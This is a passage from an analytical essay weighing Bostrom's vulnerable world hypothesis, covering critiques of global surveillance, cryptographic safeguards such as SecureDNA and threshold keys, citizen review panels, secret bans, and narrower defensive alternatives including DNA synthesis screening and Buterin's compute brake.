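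Another reader, Herb Kahler, disagreed, arguing that dictators justify extraordinary powers by pointing to foreign enemies, which a world government would not have. This is a fair point about world government in general, but it applies less to a regime against catastrophic technology, because its rulers could always cite the next invention as the threat.

In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan quotes his chapter's estimate of a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork and says he has never lost sleep over the danger. His 5 percent also covers futures in which nobody ever builds a world government, so the risk would be higher in a world that had built one. To illustrate with an invented number, if the chance of anyone building one were 25 percent, and lasting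 tyranny could arise in no other way, his estimate would imply that one in five such governments ended in lasting tyranny.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is more reassuring. It lists the obstacles facing anyone who wants to make a tyranny permanent. They would have to gain control of much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. This is difficult today. But a tyrant who captured a surveillance regime would find much of the work already done, because its builders, for good reasons, would have disarmed competing states and set up the means of detecting resistance.

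Caplan's argument explains why people might never get rid of a world tyranny once they had one. But it does not show that a democratic world government would become a tyranny, or that it would refuse to give up its monitoring while still democratic. The skeptics have to rely on Sanchez and Tabarrok for those two claims.

### Emergencies that never end

Every emergency power depends on someone's judgment that there is an emergency. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, examine what happens to that judgment when the threat is to humanity as a whole. They draw on securitization theory, from international relations, which holds that presenting something as a threat to survival lets leaders justify measures that people would not normally accept.

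Hobson and Corry distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as an army at the border, is direct and close. A risk is a condition that might allow harm at some uncertain future time. People can see when an army has gone home but not when a possibility has passed, so governments that apply emergency measures to risks may make the emergency permanent and spread it further than anyone originally wished. A regime against undiscovered black balls would be an extreme case, because its target is by definition a possibility.

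They also ask who would speak for humanity. They fear that the interests of powerful countries and their security officials would end up "posing as humanity." A government that claims to act for one nation can at least face objections from others, but an authority that claims to protect the human species can treat anyone who wants to end its powers as careless about everyone's survival.

Hobson and Corry describe Bostrom as advocating extensive emergency measures, which overstates his conditional argument. Their own case is mostly conceptual. They accept that treating distant risks as security matters might help the world prepare for them, and they do not argue that the resulting powers could never be withdrawn. They add to the skeptics' case by giving a reason why the public might never feel entitled to ask for those powers back.

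Robin Hanson is wary of basing policy on extreme scenarios. In his reply to Bostrom on Overcoming Bias, he cites the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law." He argues that an imaginary disaster that calls for more government is hard to weigh against an imaginary disaster caused by too much of it, since both are extreme and unlikely. He also thinks that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggests studying how policymakers responded to fears about nanotechnology. He still concludes that improving governance should be a priority, so that people can have its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

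Reforms that made the regime more reliable at stopping bomb makers might also make it less likely to collapse if it went wrong. Some bad governments have eventually fallen apart because they were incompetent, which gave people a way out. Hanson had long worried that a world government might rot, destroy civilization or forbid people to settle other planets. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he had missed the most worrying possibility, a competent world government with bad values.

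### What waiting is worth

If the skeptics are right that people could not undo the regime, that is a reason to postpone it, even if it might turn out to be necessary. An irreversible step removes the chance to act on what people learn later, and economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value." Bostrom's argument about timing favors acting sooner, because a regime set up after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it.

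A simple model with invented probabilities shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose the world can build the regime now or wait 20 years, and that a black ball might appear in the meantime. Half of these would give enough warning to build the regime then, and half would cause devastation first. The regime always works, but it may turn into a tyranny that nobody can end, which would be as bad as devastation.

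| Chance of a black ball in 20 years | Chance that a regime becomes a permanent tyranny | Risk of disaster if built now | Risk of disaster from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 2.75% |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 16.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 1% | about 2.5% |

If the chance of a black ball is 5 percent and the chance that a regime becomes a tyranny is 10 percent, waiting is much safer than building the regime now. Waiting carries a 2.5 percent chance of devastation and a 2.5 percent chance that the world builds the regime late, with one in ten late regimes becoming a tyranny. Even if half of all late, panicked regimes became tyrannies, the total risk would be only 3.75 percent. Building now is safer if the chance of a black ball rises to 30 percent. It is also safer if a black ball remains unlikely but people could end nine out of ten tyrannies, which would cut the risk of permanent tyranny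 from 10 percent to 1 percent.

The model somewhat overstates the value of waiting, because people who wait 20 years still have to decide what to do afterward, and waiting helps them decide only if they learn something in the meantime. They might find out how much warning real dangers give, or whether governments can be trusted to surrender smaller powers, but they could not learn that no black balls remain. Waiting may also fail to keep the choice open, because the gradual drift into surveillance that Bostrom describes could produce the system that skeptics feared anyway.

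The chance of a sudden black ball is as uncertain as the chance of tyranny. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on a historical index of lethality. Sandberg found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and he saw no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. This favors patience if the future resembles the past. Caplan also recommends patience, because few problems proved as "intolerable" as people thought at the time. He notes that many countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century grew rich, while many that waged total war on it starved. But a government has decades to notice a mistake in how it handles poverty, and it might have only a few days in Bostrom's blogger scenario.

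How bad each outcome would be also matters. The smallest event that Bostrom counts as devastation would leave 85 percent of humanity alive, and the survivors might rebuild. The tyranny Caplan describes would last a thousand years or more. Someone who compared only these two outcomes might prefer to risk devastation. That choice would be harder to justify if a black-ball weapon could kill nearly everyone, or if it remained easy to make and destroyed each attempt at rebuilding.

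Waiting is therefore better if sudden black balls are unlikely in the near future, if people could not reliably end the regime, and if the delay would teach them something or give them time to design a way to end it. Starting early is better if a black ball is fairly likely and would come with little warning, if the regime would actually stop it, and if someone outside the regime could shut it down. If sudden black balls are likely and the regime would also be permanent, neither choice is safe, and the better one depends on which disaster is more probable and which is worse.

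Sanchez's warning applies directly to the apparent compromise of building the system but keeping it on standby. In his example, the cameras are on standby for years, and the mistake was to install them. If he is right, anyone who wants to wait should leave the system unbuilt rather than build it and promise not to use it.

Some parts of the regime would be easier to reverse than others. A government can dismiss monitoring staff or let a contract lapse, but states that have disarmed may find it very hard to rearm against the authority that disarmed them. This suggests merging state power last and letting countries withdraw for as long as possible. This approach would preserve the rivals that Caplan considers so important, and people could escape a tyrant by moving to a country that had left. But someone making a virus that could kill billions could also escape monitoring there.

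## The case for monitoring designed to limit what its operators can do

The skeptics assume whoever controls a monitoring system can use it for any purpose. Sanchez's home cameras are dangerous because only a rule requires officials to get a warrant, and an official who ignores it can still see the picture. Some researchers think designers could build the rule into the equipment, so that a camera would produce no readable picture until several independent people had agreed to unlock it. Bostrom discusses this only briefly, saying it might take "some fancy cryptographic footwork." Others have worked out parts of it in detail, and a system already in use checks orders for synthetic DNA without showing them to the people who run the checks.

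### Why sharing one fact usually means sharing more

Bostrom suggests structured transparency as a safeguard. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed the name. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) applies it to rules about who can know something, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. A secret ballot is an old example, because officials can publish the total without anyone finding out how a neighbor voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog lets a guard find out that a suitcase is safe without learning what the owner packed.

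Trask and colleagues describe three problems that make such arrangements rare.

- Copying: once people hand over information, they lose control of it. The recipient can copy it and use it for something else, and often only the threat of punishment discourages this.
- Bundling: people often have to reveal many facts to prove one. A driver's license shows a bouncer much more than its owner's age, and a video that places a suspect at a station also shows everyone else who was there.
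- Recursive oversight: a society can appoint an inspector to prevent misuse, but the inspector then knows even more than the people under inspection and could misuse that knowledge. Someone has to watch the inspector, and someone else has to watch that person.

Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) add an "edit problem" in a later paper, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Whoever stores a piece of information can change it before passing it on, and the recipient may have no way to tell.

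The High-tech Panopticon's tags record everything in a kitchen to catch one kind of bomb. A freedom officer who watches the feed can describe it to a friend or alter it before a trial. The supervisors who check on the officers need to see much of the same footage.

### One DNA order from start to finish

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components. SecureDNA, a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, has a version of each. Companies that make DNA to order use it to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus or toxin. Customers don't want outsiders to read their orders, which may contain trade secrets, and the foundation doesn't want to hand out a list of dangerous sequences. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how SecureDNA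 deals with both concerns.

Suppose a laboratory orders a gene for vaccine research.

- Input privacy means that people can process information without being able to read it. The company's software cuts the order into short pieces and disguises each one with a random number. Separate computers called keyservers apply a secret key to the disguised pieces. The company then removes its random number and sends the result, still unreadable, to a database of dangerous sequences scrambled with the same key. The database software looks for exact matches. The people running the keyservers and the database never see the order.
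- Output privacy means that the recipient of an answer cannot use it to work out the information behind it. The company receives "accepted," "alert" or "denied." Someone could still reconstruct the list by submitting an enormous number of sequences and noting which ones came back denied, so the keyservers limit the rate of checks.
- Input verification means that people can confirm where information came from. Some laboratories have permission to work with dangerous viruses. Their biosafety officer signs an electronic token that exempts them from certain denials, and a physical security key confirms that the person using the token is entitled to it.
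- Output verification means that people can confirm that the processing was done properly. The company gets a signed and dated statement that the software compared a certain number of pieces with a certain version of the list. It can keep the statement as evidence in case someone later misuses the DNA.
- Flow governance means that everyone with a legitimate stake in the information has some guarantee about who can change the arrangement. SecureDNA divides the secret key among several keyservers. With five keyservers and a threshold of three, any three can do the scrambling together, while any two know nothing about the key. The shares change regularly, so a thief would have to break into three keyservers between one change and the next.

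Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. More than 99 percent of the sequences passed, and every gene the system denied was closely related to the hazard it had matched. They estimate that the system would initially deny fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide. This is good evidence that a narrow system can catch forbidden orders without anyone reading every order.

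SecureDNA is weaker evidence that the operators cannot misuse such a system. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found serious weaknesses without breaking the cryptography. The keyservers and the database did not verify the identity of the company connecting to them, so under some conditions an impostor could have evaded the rate limits that protect the list. A later version of the software fixed this. They also point out that everyone has to trust the SecureDNA Foundation, which generates the key, issues the highest-level certificates and releases the software. Dividing the key among five keyservers protects customers if two are run dishonestly, but gives much less protection against a dishonest foundation. It helps that the foundation publishes most of its code, but it does not publish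 the part that builds the list.

A company can also decline to use SecureDNA, and Baum and colleagues say that no software can prevent this. Making screening universal would take a law and someone to enforce it.

### How fast private monitoring has become

SecureDNA compares each order with a list. A regime meant to catch bomb makers would also have to connect events over time, such as someone buying glass on Monday and a battery on Friday. The monitors would need to keep some record of each person's past actions without being able to read it.

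*Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (2025) defines what such monitoring would have to achieve by comparing it with an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy third party. The person under observation and the authority both give their secrets to this third party, who remembers everything but announces only whether the person has broken the rule. A private monitoring method is secure if neither side can learn more from it than from the third party. It would let the authority detect violations without learning everyone's secrets. *Monitoring in the Dark* (2025) shows that a technique of this kind can work for physical systems, such as drone traffic over a city, though it is practical only under certain conditions.

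The main obstacle has been speed. Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing The Secret*, report that earlier methods often needed tens of minutes to check even simple rules. Their method divides the work among several computers. Suppose a device reports the number 200 to three of them. It picks two random numbers, say 91 and 230, and then chooses 135 as the third so that the three add up to 456, which leaves 200 after subtracting 256. Each computer receives one number, and someone who stole two of them would still know nothing about the 200. The computers can keep running totals of the numbers they receive, and other techniques let them multiply and compare hidden values. In most of the tests, which included monitoring blood sugar and checking whether something had stayed inside a boundary, each check took well under a second.

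These rules are far simpler than recognizing the early stages of bomb making on video. The method also assumes that every computer follows the agreed procedure, even if some operators secretly pool their data to learn more. Sherman and colleagues call this a very weak assumption about attackers. A government that had taken over some of the computers could change what they did. The method's speed is still important progress, because a system that protects privacy but takes half an hour to raise an alarm could easily lose out to an intrusive one that takes a second.

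### Drexler's filters and Nielsen's question

In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler sketches a system for detecting plans for hijackings, bombs or biological attacks. AI software examines rich data sources inside a sealed computing environment and can follow any clue, but it can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators cannot browse the data. They can make a limited number of queries, each tied to a case, and filters reject questions outside the permitted scope. If there is strong evidence of a serious threat, investigators can obtain more information, much as they would with a subpoena. Sensitive steps can require several keyholders to agree, and overseers can withdraw access if they discover abuse.

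The limit on queries would prevent mass surveillance, but not necessarily persecution. If investigators worldwide could look up only 1,000 people a day, they could still look up 365,000 a year, or about one person in 22,000. That would be enough to follow many opposition politicians, journalists and judges. Preventing this would depend on the filters, and somebody has to decide which cases the filters should allow as legitimate.

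Drexler notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of their missile sites, with restrictions that protected other secrets. This is evidence that hostile governments can agree to limited transparency. It is weaker evidence about arrangements between a government and its own citizens, because each superpower could inspect the other and withdraw from the agreement, while a person wearing a tag could not inspect the government or withdraw.

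He acknowledges that large systems need complicated software, offer attackers more ways in, and must earn people's trust in how they are designed and run. Another weakness of his proposal is that the sealed environment would contain almost everything. If its protections failed, or a later government removed them, the data that Sanchez worried about would already be in one place.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen asks more broadly whether anyone could develop "provably beneficial surveillance," which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. He uses "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where they are appropriate and strong practical safeguards elsewhere, rather than a mathematical proof that a government is benevolent.

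Nielsen is hopeful partly because earlier surveillance organizations were so badly designed from the point of view of the people they watched. Most had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and faced no effective competition. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen. Yet serious abuse by Apple seems rare, and he wants to know why. One plausible answer is that Apple has competitors, has to obey courts and cannot send anyone to prison. A global regime would have police and no competitors. Nielsen says that surveillance tends naturally toward monopoly, which makes the lack of competition hard to fix.

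He gives no design and says that developing one would take extensive further research. He lists some things that "beneficial" should include, such as privacy and the freedom to pursue most science, but leaves the definition unfinished and doesn't say who would settle it. He also admits he is extremely uneasy about the power that technological solutions give to the people who build them.

### Six keys out of nine

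Bostrom's requirement that several independent parties give permission could be met by a set number of them rather than all. Cryptographers can divide a key so that any group of a chosen size can unlock the data together, while any smaller group gets no information. The US standards agency NIST is standardizing such methods, but Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) found that researchers still used different definitions of security for them.

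Suppose there are nine keyholders and the system runs only if six approve. Six would have to collude to misuse it, and any four could stop it, because only five would be left. If there are *n* keyholders and *t* must approve, misuse takes *t* people and stopping the system takes *n* − *t* + 1. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising the threshold by one means that misuse takes one more person and stopping the system takes one fewer.

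Suppose each keyholder has a one in ten chance of being corrupt and a separate one in ten chance of being unreachable in an emergency.

| Approvals needed, out of nine | Number who can misuse the system | Number who can stop it | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too many are unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,100 |
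| 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 in 12 million | about 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 in a billion | about 3 in 5 |

The best threshold depends on which failure would be worse. A threshold of six keyholders may be too high if a few hours without monitoring could mean a pandemic, but too low if the greater danger is a tyranny that nobody can remove. Adding keyholders can reduce both risks, but it also means more people to reach in a hurry.

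The chances in the table are reassuring only if the keyholders are independent. If one superpower appoints six of the nine, a single government can misuse the system. If all nine use the same software, one flaw could expose every key. Protection from collusion therefore depends more on who the keyholders are than on whether the threshold is six or seven.

A high threshold for using a shared key increases the risk of being locked out, as the International Association for Cryptologic Research, cryptographers' main academic society, found in November 2025. It had divided the key to its online election among three trustees and required all three to unlock the result. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, describes how one trustee irretrievably lost his share, which forced the association to void the election. As heise online's *WTF* observed,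 collusion had seemed a much greater risk than being locked out. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reported that the association would switch to requiring two of three trustees, which protects against one lost key but lets two dishonest trustees read the votes. The association could hold another election, but a surveillance regime that lost its keys during an attack might not be able to recover in time.

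Whether the vote is on continuing the monitoring or on stopping it matters as much as the number of votes required. Suppose the nine keyholders vote every year, and five want to end the monitoring while four want to keep it. The monitoring ends if six votes are needed to continue it, but goes on, even though most keyholders oppose it, if six are needed to stop it. Like a vote on continuing, a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it, puts the burden on those who want to continue.

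Cryptography is better suited to enforcing a rule that surveillance needs approval to continue than to enforcing a vote to stop it. If the keyholders refuse to use their keys, new recordings stay unreadable without anyone else having to act, whereas a vote to stop a system that runs by default works only if somebody obeys it. In either case, the keyholders cannot recall what investigators have already read or copied.

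The two decisions could also have different thresholds. Identifying a person in a recording might require approval from six of nine people, for example, while renewing the whole system each year would require only five. This would make individual searches hard to abuse without letting four people end the regime when the other five wanted to keep it.

### What the keys do not control

If its assumptions hold, cryptography can guarantee that only certain people see certain data. It can also let an auditor confirm that the software followed its rules without seeing the recordings. Trask and colleagues consider this a solution to the recursive oversight problem. It is a good solution to the part that concerns what overseers know, but overseers also have power. An auditor who has never seen a recording can still take a bribe to certify a corrupt system, and keyholders can still trade their approval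 for political favors.

The keyholders also have no control over the police. A president who wanted to arrest an opponent might not need any recordings, and one who did need them could order officers to threaten the keyholders until six cooperated. If the police obey the president and not the courts, dividing the key among more people adds little protection, because the police can threaten them too.

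The keys also cannot prevent the government from building a second system alongside the official one, which would continue to pass its audits. Officials could install ordinary cameras next to the protected ones. They could also change the tags' software to send an encrypted copy of each recording to the official system and a readable copy somewhere else.

Trask and colleagues recognize that their tools are "morally agnostic." Someone could follow every privacy rule and still use the results to manipulate people. They say that anyone who calls an information flow ideal should have to specify who it is ideal for.

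The technical limits would still be worth having. Under Sanchez's warrant scheme, a corrupt official only has to ignore a rule. To misuse a well-designed system with six keyholders, the official must win over all six or build something new, which takes time and money and involves people who might talk. In a country with independent courts and newspapers, the delay could give someone time to expose the plan. The delay would help much less where the government already controlled the courts and newspapers.

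### A panel of 100 citizens

In Bostrom's citizen-panel variant of the Panopticon, 100 randomly chosen viewers vote on each flagged clip, and ten votes are enough to send it to the authorities. A dictator would find it hard to bribe the viewers because each clip has a new random panel.

The panel's accuracy depends heavily on how suspicious the viewers are. If each independently votes yes on an innocent scene 5 percent of the time, about 2.8 percent of innocent scenes go forward. At 10 percent, about 55 percent go forward. If viewers became twice as suspicious, they would therefore send almost 20 times as many innocent people's recordings to the authorities. In practice the votes would not be independent, because a frightening news story could make all 100 viewers more suspicious at once.

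The panel would work well for dangers that people can recognize. If each viewer votes yes on a real plot 20 percent of the time, the authorities receive 99.8 percent of such scenes. But a new way to make a pathogen might look like ordinary laboratory work. If only 5 percent of viewers find it suspicious, the panel will keep more than 97 percent of such plots from reaching the authorities. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would also expose more innocent people.

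The panels would also have to review a very large number of scenes. Even if the software raised only one false alarm per million person-days, 8 billion people would generate 8,000 false alarms a day, requiring 800,000 viewings at 100 per alarm. The panels would forward about 230 innocent scenes a day if viewers voted yes 5 percent of the time, and about 4,400 if they did so 10 percent of the time. If the software instead wrongly flagged each person once a year, everyone in the world would have to watch a clip about every four days.

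If 8,000 people in the world wanted to destroy civilization and each did something detectable once a year, the software would flag about 22 real plots a day among the 8,000 false alarms, so almost everyone whose home was shown to 100 strangers would be innocent. Blurring faces might not protect them, because a viewer could recognize a room or a voice, or film the screen.

### Bans with secret reasons

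The authorities may also be unable to tell the citizens on the panel what to look for. This is the most serious objection to relying on structured transparency, and it applies to the whole regime. An auditor can confirm that the software enforced a ban on glass correctly, but not that the ban is needed. While the reason stays secret, the public can't tell a necessary ban from one that officials invented for their own convenience.

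Private monitoring could make the secrecy worse. In the method Karimi and colleagues developed, the monitored party learns whether it has broken the rule but not what the rule is. That makes sense for an auditor's test that would be useless if the company knew about it, but citizens would be living under a law they were not allowed to read. One safeguard is that every monitoring computer has the rule, so if independent organizations ran the computers, any of those organizations could object to a rule that targeted protesters.

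Howard Morland's 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive* shows how hard it is for the public to judge a government's claim that the reason for its secrecy is itself dangerous. According to Bostrom, the magazine published the article despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as "born secret," meaning that it is classified wherever it came from until the government officially releases it. Readers could decide for themselves whether the article was dangerous only by reading it. The magazine's supporters could argue that a government that defends drastic actions with secret evidence is not accountable to its citizens.

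Morland's argument was reasonable for the hydrogen bomb, because explaining how one works does not give anyone the materials to build it. If nuclear weapons had been as easy to make as they are in Bostrom's story, the same article could have enabled someone to destroy cities. Yet the secret would probably get out if enough people knew it. If 50 physicists each had an independent 5 percent chance of publishing it, there would be about a 92 percent chance that at least one did. Secrecy might then leave the public unable to judge the ban while delaying publication only briefly.

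The regime could reduce the problem by letting a few cleared reviewers see the evidence and publish their verdict without the reasons. Governments and critics of the regime could each choose some of the reviewers. But this recreates the recursive oversight problem, and cryptography can do little to solve it here. It can let an auditor check a calculation without seeing the data, but a reviewer has to understand a weapon to decide whether it justifies a ban. Replacing the reviewers regularly would make them harder to capture, but more people would learn the secret. With nine reviewers at a time, each serving three years, 90 people would learn it over 30 years.

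The authorities could also disclose the reasons later. Drexler suggests keeping sensitive information closed while it is useful to an attacker and opening it to scrutiny afterward. This would work well for records of whom investigators searched and why, and it would also work for information about a virus once everyone had a vaccine. Baum and colleagues mention a related idea for DNA orders, in which trusted parties would hold the keys to old encrypted records and release the keys after a catastrophe so that investigators could trace its source. But delayed disclosure would not work for a recipe that never stops being dangerous.

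A third reply is to keep as little secret as possible. Baum and colleagues designed SecureDNA so that nobody would need to know the full list of hazards, and scientists could add new ones without telling each other. That protects the information, but if nobody can read the list, nobody can check it for entries that don't belong there. In the version that Sherman and colleagues analyzed, a curator has access to the list. The SecureDNA team told them that most known hazards already appear in public documents and that secrecy matters mainly for the few new ones. A regime could publish most of its banned list, keep a short part secret, and review that part more strictly.

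Even for the secret bans, officials could publish how many there were, how old each one was and how many arrests it had led to. If the police had arrested 40,000 people under a single secret ban, citizens would have reason to demand a review even if they didn't know the recipe behind it. For a material as common as glass, the authorities would have to announce the ban so that people could obey it, and only the reason would stay secret. But the announcement would be a clue to that reason, like the ban on physics in Bostrom's story.

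## The case for narrower controls and defensive technology instead

Without a universal monitoring system, nobody would need nine keyholders or rotating reviewers. Some people would rather control a few dangerous technologies separately and put the rest of the effort into defenses such as vaccines and air filters. They think this makes mistakes easier to correct, because a government can repeal a bad licensing rule and leave everything else in place.

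### The partial measures in Bostrom's paper

Bostrom lists several controls of this kind himself, all of them for biotechnology. Governments could run background checks on staff in some laboratories and monitor their work. They could require licenses for amateur genetic engineering and limit access to some advanced instruments and information. They could also leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, an idea Bostrom discussed with Chris Anderson at TED.

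He expects these measures to give partial protection against a limited set of black balls. They work where a dangerous project depends on a bottleneck, such as a machine that few people own. They also don't affect most people, since someone who never orders DNA has nothing to report. A biologist who thinks the licensing rule is foolish can campaign against it without having to show that civilization would survive the end of all monitoring.

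### A map of dangerous technologies

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, offers two additions to Bostrom's proposals, which he says are not criticisms. The first is a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, showing which inventions lead to which others and where the dangerous ones lie. Bostrom's image of drawing balls from an urn makes invention look like a matter of chance. Ćirković compares this to how a broken-down car looks to its driver, who sees thousands of parts and can't tell which one failed. A good mechanic knows roughly how the parts work together, and therefore where to look. Researchers with a similar understanding of technology could identify the dangerous inventions, Bostrom's "black balls", in advance and avoid developing them.

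A sufficiently complete map might show that no black balls remain, giving the regime the end point it otherwise lacks. It could also give officials grounds to lift a ban on research that turned out to be harmless. Ćirković concedes that such a map is far off, and replies to doubters that people have often declared things impossible shortly before someone did them. That is a fair reason to try, but officials would want to know that the map was complete before ending a regime. The apocalyptic residual could also use an accurate map to find black balls, so somebody would have to keep parts of it secret.

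Ćirković's second proposal is to reduce totalitarianism. He suggests that it radicalizes a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use a black ball because they want to destroy everything, so there would be fewer of them without it. His main case is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional case is thin evidence, and the same novel has an American billionaire who reaches a similar position through environmentalism.

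If he is right, though, an oppressive regime would be harder to end. Suppose 8,000 people want to destroy civilization, and a regime that stops 99 percent of them is so brutal that their number grows to 80,000. The regime still reduces the threat while it lasts, because only 800 get through. But anyone who switched it off would face ten times as many potential attackers as there were before it began.

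### Antidotes

Maxwell Tabarrok, who argued that a surveillance regime would cling to power, also thinks that Bostrom underrates inventions that make other inventions less dangerous. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system might stop bioterrorism, as might strict surveillance of laboratories. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, he suggests blast-resistant buildings, or vehicles that would let people live much farther apart.

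He assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote and that civilization is safe if the antidote arrives first or at the same time. On these assumptions, inventing many things at once reduces the risk. If ten inventions remain, including one black ball and its antidote, and they arrive one at a time in random order, there is a 50 percent chance that the black ball comes first. The chance falls to 44 percent if they arrive in pairs and to 28 percent if they arrive in two batches of five. He also thinks faster research helps. If an antidote would follow ten years after a black ball, doubling the pace of research would cut the dangerous period to five years.

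A commenter under his essay replied that discovering a defense is different from having it in place. Some weapons need to work only once, in one place, while the defense has to work continuously and everywhere. At 50 million doses a day, giving one dose of a new vaccine to 8.2 billion people would take more than five months, and faster research would not by itself get the factories built. The commenter acknowledged that, on the other side, far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

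Tabarrok answered that relative cost decides the matter. If it costs an attacker $5 to infect someone, a vaccine might have to cost $1 a dose. He was willing to define an antidote as something cheap and powerful enough to counter the black ball. With that definition, the argument about timing works, but its first assumption becomes much harder to believe. Most dangers probably have some countermeasure, but not necessarily one that is cheap, effective and ready in time.

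The commenter's point is somewhat too strong for contagious diseases, because a defense can stop an epidemic without reaching everyone. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once people prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. If air filters prevented half, masks and isolation would need to prevent just over a third of the rest. Defense against nuclear weapons doesn't work this way, since protecting two-thirds of cities does not protect the others.

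Tabarrok also warns supporters of narrow controls that a clumsy ban can hold back antidotes along with weapons, and that harmless people are the most likely to obey it. His example is laser isotope separation, a cheaper way to enrich uranium. If the United States or the United Nations banned it, companies making fuel for power stations would comply, while North Korea might carry on.

### Buterin's defenses and his brake on computing

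Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up the development of defensive technologies in particular. He set out the idea in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism," and discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) imagines an epidemic in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and people carry pocket devices that detect the new virus. About 60 percent of the population follow basic precautions, and the outbreak fades within two months without anyone being forced to do anything.

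Buterin wants defenses that don't give more power to a central authority. He cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of the centralized alternative, and objects that the center is often a source of danger itself. He argues that governments funded risky virus research that may have started the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to accept that the virus spread through the air. Scientists outside the organization could publish their disagreement, and individual countries could act on it. Correcting such a mistake would be much harder if one authority made the rules for everyone and could ban research that contradicted it.

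Critics concerned about AI told Buterin that defenses would take decades, while dangerous AI might be only a few years away. He responded with two possible restraints. He prefers legal liability, under which people could sue those who use, provide or develop an AI system that causes harm. He would consider extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure their equipment. Liability would not require anyone to keep and revise a list of what is banned. But it would not deter someone willing to die, and Buterin admits that it does not apply to armed forces.

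If liability were not enough, he would favor being able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment (Windows Central quotes the same range from his original text). Each industrial AI machine would contain a chip that let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three international institutions, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would cover every machine, so nobody could quietly exempt an army or a favored company. Laptops and other consumer devices would be unaffected.

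Requiring every signer to renew the system each week is good for accountability, but a single missing signature would shut it down. If each of three signers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a given week, the chance of an accidental shutdown would be about 14 percent a year. The designers would need backup keys or a grace period.

Ending a deliberate pause could be harder than starting one. Any one of the three institutions could start a pause by declining to sign. Because the weekly signatures do not enforce the limit of one to two years, that institution could continue the pause for as long as it liked, even if the other two wanted to resume. This is a "reverse veto," the power of one member to block the end of a measure with no expiry date. A rule requiring only two signatures after the second year would remove this power, but the chips would have to contain that rule from the start.

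Buterin regards both restraints as stopgaps, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what requires a supercomputer today. The brake would weaken with time unless someone extended it to consumer devices. He expects the nuisance of weekly signatures to discourage that, but a government that had come to depend on the brake might accept the nuisance.

### How DNA screening works

DNA synthesis screening is the most developed narrow control. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, which showed that someone could build a dangerous virus from ordered parts. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only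 from providers that followed its rules. In May 2025 a presidential order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

As with SecureDNA, the first step is to compare the order with a list of hazards, called "sequences of concern" in the American rules. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, software under the 2024 framework checked every overlapping stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. Checking shorter stretches catches smaller fragments of a virus, but it also tends to flag more harmless genes, because unrelated organisms are more likely to share short sequences than long ones.

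A provider doesn't have to refuse an order that matches the list. It can check who the customer is and whether the work is legitimate. Under ASPR guidance, everyone involved should keep records when such DNA is transferred. Unlike the ban on glass in Bostrom's story, the list marks orders that need an explanation, and a scientist with a good one can still get the DNA.

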